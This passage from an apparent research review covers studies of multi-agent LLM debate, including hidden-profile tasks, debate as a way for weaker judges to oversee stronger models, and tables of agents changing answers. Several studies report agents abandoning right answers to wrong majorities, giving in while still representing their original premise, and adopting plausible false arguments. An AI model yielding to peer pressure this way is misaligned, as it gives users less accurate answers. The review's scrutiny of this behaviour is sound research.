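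Each group had ten minutes to chat. Some had no help, some saw a message encouraging everyone to share, and others had a human or GPT-4o as a facilitator. The facilitators had no facts about the cities. Their job was to make sure everyone contributed and keep track of the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

| Support | Every member added a new fact (%) | Stated facts favoured Eldoron (%) | Group chose Eldoron (%) |
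|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 60 | 31 |
| Message | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| Human facilitator | 47 | 47 | 30 |
| GPT-4o facilitator | 61 | 63 | 23 |

Groups with GPT-4o brought up an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. The increase seems to have come mainly from people who would otherwise have added nothing. Still, these groups were no more likely to choose Eldoron. Final choices did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but with about 70 groups in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

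At least 40% of the GPT-4o groups stated enough facts to favour Eldoron and then chose another city. Myloria's score was also more strongly associated with groups' choices than Eldoron's. This fits the idea that people kept favouring the city that looked best at first, but the design can't establish it. Choosing another city isn't necessarily a mistake, since a group might reasonably care more about transport than humidity. The evacuation task leaves less room for such differences in judgment because the pooled facts rule out the wrong options.

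GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for human facilitators, and some participants found them disruptive or felt rushed. AI agents don't face the same limits on reading and typing time, so a facilitator might help them more. The stronger lesson for AI debate is that experimenters should measure separately whether agents disclose facts and whether they use them.

### When only the debaters have read the text

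In some debates before a judge, only the two debaters have read the passage that the question is about, so the judge has to rely on their arguments. Khan and colleagues ran an influential version in 2024 using QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews this research and reports that debate can beat consultancy by bringing evidence from the passage to the judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse with consultancy when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

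Opposing goals may solve part of the hidden-profile problem, because a debater has a strong incentive to mention facts that hurt its opponent, while agents trying to agree may see no reason to bring up inconvenient ones. Debaters can only mention facts they know, so these experiments let both sides read the whole passage.

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence rather than exposing faulty reasoning. Debate's gains over consultancy were also smaller in later tests on mathematics, programming and logic.

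Debaters in the QuALITY experiments could also use quotations that a program had checked against the passage. Suppose they are debating whether Mara was at home at three o'clock. One debater quotes her saying, "I went home at noon." The other quotes a guard who saw her at the station at three. Both quotations would pass the check, but only the guard's shows that Mara's is misleading, and a lone adviser could leave it out. A quotation can't prove that the passage never mentions something, so a debate about missing evidence still depends partly on trust.

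Checked quotations should therefore help most when an opponent can add the context they leave out, but comparing debate with consultancy doesn't measure their effect. An experimenter could measure it by showing judges the same debates with and without the marks that identify genuine quotations.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeats the objection, made in earlier work on weak models judging strong ones, that superhuman AI would probably differ from its human judges in reasoning, creativity and knowledge, as well as in access to a text. A judge who succeeds when given the missing sentence may still fail when the argument is too difficult to follow.

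### How closely the tasks resemble real work

Hidden profiles are designed so that the facts everyone knows point away from the right answer. In real work, shared facts may well point towards it, and HiddenBench doesn't show how often they mislead. Its scores therefore measure how well agents handle misleading shared facts, not how often a typical group of agents would fail.

The tasks are also small enough that dividing the information is unnecessary. A designer could put all eleven facts about the evacuation in a single prompt, and an agent with all the facts usually does better than an ordinary discussion. Communication matters more when the material is too long or too confidential for one agent. Li and colleagues give the example of three agents diagnosing a system failure, one with network logs, one with hardware sensors and one with software errors. Those agents couldn't paste thousands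 of log entries into a discussion, so they would have to recognise which entries matter. Forcing agents to disclose a few short facts doesn't test that skill.

Other features make the constructed tasks harder than they need to be. Agents in HiddenBench aren't told that their information differs, but the designer of a diagnostic system would know this and could state it in every prompt. The designer could also require each agent to report its evidence before recommending an answer.

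Wang and colleagues used a hospital task that is closer to real work because it divides an actual patient record. The best-informed agent did better alone than any of the groups, which shows that dividing information doesn't always create a hidden profile.

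## What transcripts and working systems show

A final score doesn't show how a group reached its answer, so researchers also compare each agent's answers before and after it reads the others' messages.

### Counting changed answers

The basic tool is a table that sorts answers by whether they were right before and after a round. Suppose five agents each answer 20 questions, and 60 of their 100 answers are right. The table shows two debates that both end with 60 right answers.

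| Before and after | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 58 | 40 |
| Right, then wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 38 | 20 |

Accuracy changes by the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, which is zero in both debates. But in debate 2 the agents corrected half of their wrong answers and abandoned a third of their right ones. Keeping the corrections and preventing the new errors would raise accuracy to 80% in debate 2, but only to 62% in debate 1. The last row can also hide changes from one wrong answer to another.

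*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports how answers changed during ordinary debate on MMLU. Answers stayed right in 66.81% of cases, went from right to wrong in 14.85%, went from wrong to right in 6.11% and stayed wrong in 12.23%. The agents corrected 33% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 18% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell from 81.7% to 72.9% because they started with far more right answers than wrong ones. The paper promotes a rival method, so the size of this drop needs independent confirmation.

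### Changes that happen without peers

Agents may change an answer simply because they are prompted again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by giving 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions to five GPT-4o agents. On 1,040 questions where the first answers differed, each agent answered again in three separate runs. It reconsidered alone in one run, saw the other agents' answers in another, and also saw their reasoning in the third.

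| Second attempt | Agents that changed their answer (%) | Agents' accuracy on disputed questions (%) | Vote's accuracy on all questions (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| With peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| With answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

More than a third of the agents changed their answers when they reconsidered alone, without reading anyone else's. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading other agents' answers and reasoning raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points but left the vote's accuracy the same, because 107 group answers became right and 107 became wrong.

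To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the agents that kept their answers when reconsidering alone. Of these, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer when shown only their peers' answers. These 960 switches included 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 changes from one wrong answer to another. About half as many agents, 487, switched only when they also saw the reasoning, and these switches included 146 corrections and 166 new errors.

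The 29.3% figure probably overstates the influence of peers. On another benchmark, repeating a request to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22.4% of comparisons, so an agent that kept its answer in one rerun might have changed it by chance in the next. Because the peers run on the same model, a chance change will often match an answer one of them has given.

Of the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer to copy. When a right answer was available, beneficial switches were more common than harmful ones (33.1% versus 24.4%, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer).

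### Right answers abandoned under pressure

Agents often give way to a majority, but how often depends on whether the majority is right. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports these rates, in percent, from a test of ordinary debate with Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Right minority gave way to wrong majority | Wrong minority gave way to right majority |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3 | 65.2 |
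| Competition mathematics | 51.4 | 73.9 |
| School science | 22.5 | 74.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7 | 79.3 |

If agents only counted answers, they should give up right and wrong minority answers at similar rates. Agents that were right resisted more, so they must have had some other reason to, such as sounder reasoning or greater confidence. Still, on three of the four sets, agents kept a right minority answer less often than they gave up a wrong one. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents kept right minority answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones, so resistance to a majority depends on the model and the task.

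*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested groups of ten identical agents over three rounds. It compared debate with revising alone and with reading reasoning about unrelated problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Questions and model | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone | Vote after unrelated text |
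|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9 | 18.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral 3 8B | 70.0 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9 | 18.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Academic subjects, Ministral 3 8B | 14.8 | 17.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Academic subjects, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 15.8 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

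Ministral's 70% figure is the most striking, but it doesn't look like conformity. On those questions, its agents adopted the most common peer answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed less after debate than after revising alone. They may have run out of space, since replies on arithmetic were limited to 350 tokens. The researchers had raised the limit to 1,024 on academic subjects because shorter replies, especially Ministral's, often broke the required format. On those subjects, with the higher limit, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its right answers.

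Conformity is a better explanation for the other two models. Their agents adopted the most common peer answer 58% to 86% of the time, and agreed more after debate than after revising alone. The share of wrong answers that Qwen's agents corrected was larger than the share of right answers they abandoned, yet the group still did worse than agents revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to the vote. A simpler explanation is that agents revising alone corrected more mistakes or abandoned fewer right answers.

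Studies disagree about whether agents more often change their answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports more changes from right to wrong, while Hao and colleagues found at least as many corrections as new errors among peer-related changes in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Differences in starting accuracy could explain the disagreement.

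### When agreement stops being evidence

Conformity can make a group look more certain without making it much more accurate. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared three identical agents debating for three rounds with agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy over the original vote by 1.2 percentage points with both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B, and by an inconclusive 0.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B. But after debating, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than after reconsidering alone.

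To express this loss of independence, Batra and colleagues convert three agents into an equivalent number of independent voters,

3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' results. If ρ is 0.25, the three agents are worth two independent voters. If it is 0.95, they are worth 1.03. After twelve rounds on questions that agents had initially disputed, debating groups were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents who reconsidered alone.

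Debate can produce a low number without doing harm, since agents who all adopted one member's correct proof would also tend to succeed or fail together. But once agents have read one another's answers, the third agent to agree adds almost no evidence. Groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

### Agents that give in but keep their premise

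An agent may state the majority's answer while still computing a step towards its own. Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this in *Silent Dissent*, using questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the discussion mentions. The agent first answered correctly alone. Three scripted peers then asserted the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again.

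As the agent began its second answer, the researchers translated the activity in the model's middle and later layers into a ranking of possible words. They measured how often the intermediate fact appeared in the top 100 and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the fact was no easier to detect than that entity. The "hidden" columns come from runs where the agent couldn't see its own first answer.

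| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Score among agents that gave in, visible | Score among agents that gave in, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Many agents that gave in still represented the premise behind their original answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, artificially strengthening that premise brought back the original answer in 41% of cases, while strengthening an unrelated entity did so in 8%. This had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou avoid calling the premise a belief. A score near zero also doesn't prove that an agent has dropped the premise.

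The peers repeated a sentence and gave no arguments, so the experiment shows how agents respond to social pressure more than how they respond to debate. The pressure is also unusually easy to resist on questions about capital cities, like the one in the example. Agents on three of the four models never gave in on such questions, so the results for those models come from other facts, such as people's birthplaces. The more useful finding for designers is that seeing its own first answer can strongly affect whether an agent gives in. Hiding that answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, although it made Llama give in less often.

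### What agents tell one another

Tables of changed answers don't show what the messages contained. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, classified the content of 41,330 discussions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and computer code. Each group had three agents on the same model and up to three rounds. The researchers compared five structures:

- agents speak in turn, without roles;
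- agents speak in turn, with roles;
- two agents argue opposite sides before a judge;
- agents answer independently, then read and revise until a majority agrees;
- agents answer independently, then read and revise before a vote.

They divided replies into passages and gave each passage one of five labels: an answer, reasoning, verification of earlier work, a reference to another agent, or a statement that the answer is unchanged. Two people developed the labels on a sample of 400 discussions. GPT-4o then labelled the full set, agreeing with human labels 92% of the time on discussions set aside for checking. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained verification or a reference to another agent, for groups running on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

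| Structure | Mathematics: verification | Mathematics: reference | Knowledge and reasoning: verification | Knowledge and reasoning: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, no roles | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| In turn, with roles | 20.8 | 10.8 | 21.9 | 0.8 |
| Opposite sides and a judge | 44.2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 36.3 |
| Read and revise until agreement | 8.9 | 29.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Read and revise, then vote | 9.5 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

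In the read-and-revise structures, which most resemble the standard procedure of Du and colleagues, agents answering knowledge and reasoning questions almost never checked earlier work or mentioned one another. An agent can use a message without mentioning it, but little in these transcripts reads as debate. Agents with opposing roles engaged with one another far more, presumably because they were prompted to.

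Chun and Ahmed also reran the discussions with each kind of passage masked. They conclude that reasoning and verification are critical, but the results don't support a general rule. With Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, masking reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.6 points when agents spoke in turn with roles, but raised it by 18.1 points when they had no roles.

Some of the figures are also impossible or nearly so. One is a gain of 70.42 points on an accuracy of 34.88%, which would put accuracy above 100%. Another is a 31-point fall attributed to removing references that appeared in 0.09% of replies. Each discussion had at most nine replies, so fewer than 1% of discussions could have contained those references. The counts of what agents wrote are therefore more useful than the estimates of what each kind of passage contributed.

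To fix this, the researchers required agents to include reasoning, verification and references, and sent incomplete replies back for up to three revisions. This recovered as many as 86% of failures in one category. But agents had failed those questions only after the researchers masked part of the discussion, so much of the recovery may be a return to normal. Among questions that agents failed both with and without masking, average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%. The researchers applied the fix only to failed cases, so they didn't measure how often it would make right answers wrong.

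### Friendly and hostile debate

Instructions about tone change how much agents say they agree, but have much less effect on the answers they choose. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested this on 50 political and social survey questions that have no right answer. Groups of two or three agents ran on one model, on three models from the GPT-5.6 family, or on models from three developers.

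On friendly turns, the program prompted an agent to seek common ground and concede points with merit. On hostile turns, it prompted the agent to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone. After each reply, the agent reported how much it agreed with the message it had answered and gave its current answer to the survey question. The table shows results for pairs, in percent.

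| Models | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Turns on which agents changed their survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| Different developers | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The last column covers all three tones. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly qualified their agreement, while models from different developers more often disagreed mildly. Agents disagreed strongly in only 9 of 7,797 replies. They ended the debate with their original survey answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

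The labels alone could mislead, because an agent can support a peer's conclusion while attacking the reasons given for it. In one debate, two agents both completely disagreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. One agent, under a hostile instruction, challenged the other's claim that university is a fundamental right but still reported strong agreement overall. The other revised its explanation but kept its answer.

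Agents may also have kept their answers because they faced little opposition. In pairs running on the same model, the peer had just reported strong agreement in about two thirds of the sampled turns. So Qian privately instructed some agents to oppose the central conclusion of the message they were answering. Their peers then reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7%, but changed their survey answers in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%.

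Seeing their own earlier answers may have made these agents hard to persuade, as it did for some of Ni and Zou's. Qwen3.8-27B gave its own answer an average probability of 45.9% before the prompt included that answer and 93.0% afterward. Survey questions also offer no proof or calculation to settle a disagreement. Qian's results therefore don't show whether a hostile tone would help agents find mistakes in mathematics, where they can check an objection.

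### New facts, arguments and copied answers

When a transcript shows an agent changing its answer from 245 to 205, there are at least three possible reasons. The agent may have learned a fact it didn't have, found a peer's argument convincing, or copied the answer. Its explanation is weak evidence of which occurred, because the agent may write it after settling on the answer.

Batra and colleagues tested the timing by making agents answer immediately after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that changed their answers in the full debate, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of cases with Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% with Llama and 48.5% with Gemma. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. An early decision doesn't prove copying, though, since an agent may be persuaded by an argument while reading it.

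They also tested the parts of a message separately. With Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds of choosing that answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, while seeing the reasoning without its final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning clearly had influence, but it may still contain the answer after the last line is removed. For example, an agent can copy 205 from "180 plus 25 minutes is 205".

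Persuasion doesn't guarantee learning either. In another test by Hao and colleagues, a peer defended a wrong answer on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. All the messages supported wrong answers, so the test can't show whether agents prefer sound arguments to unsound ones.

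A better test would give the same agent, with the same first answer, a different version of a peer's message in each run. In the train-journey example, agent B starts with 245 and might read the following versions:

| What B reads | What a switch to 205 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing new; B just answers again | B's answer was unstable |
| "205" | Copying |
| "205", with working from an unrelated problem | A response to the look of an argument |
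| "9:40 to 12:40 is 180 minutes, and 25 minutes remain" | Use of the argument, because B has to finish the sum |

Researchers would repeat each version and compare how often B switched, because some agents would switch without reading anything. They would also test equally long working that contained a mistake. If B accepted the flawed working as often as the sound working, it would be open to persuasion but not checking what it read.

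To test whether B uses a new fact, the fact must be one B doesn't already have. Suppose B has answered 205 minutes, and only A knows that clocks at the destination are an hour ahead, which makes the journey 145 minutes. A tells B about the clocks without giving an answer or a calculation. If B changes its answer to 145, and seldom does so when simply asked again, it probably used the fact. When the fact and the answer arrive together in a discussion, it is harder to tell whether B used the fact or copied the answer.

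The labels on messages and the descriptions of peers also need to stay the same across versions. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, labelling a message as the agent's own earlier opinion multiplied the odds that the agent followed it by 2.1 to 3.7, although the wording was identical. Choi and colleagues found the opposite preference, for answers labelled as a peer's, in most of their tests, so the direction depends on the model or the prompt. Describing a peer as having a good track record influenced all three of Batra's models more than giving it the title of professor did.

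### Records from working systems

Outside a benchmark, operators usually don't know which answer is right. They can count how often agents agree or change their answers, but they can't tell which changes are corrections and which are new errors until someone checks the results.

From the first answers alone, Hao and colleagues predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but much less well which of those changes would do harm. They then picked the fifth of agents most likely to switch and told them to stay independent. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to pick agents that were right and at high risk of switching, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

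A product's makers could test whether debate or review between agents contributes to its success by rerunning a sample of real tasks without the other agents' messages, but with the same models, tools and number of attempts. Automated tests could judge both sets of results for software, and experts could judge medical or legal advice without knowing which answers came from agents that had read one another's work.
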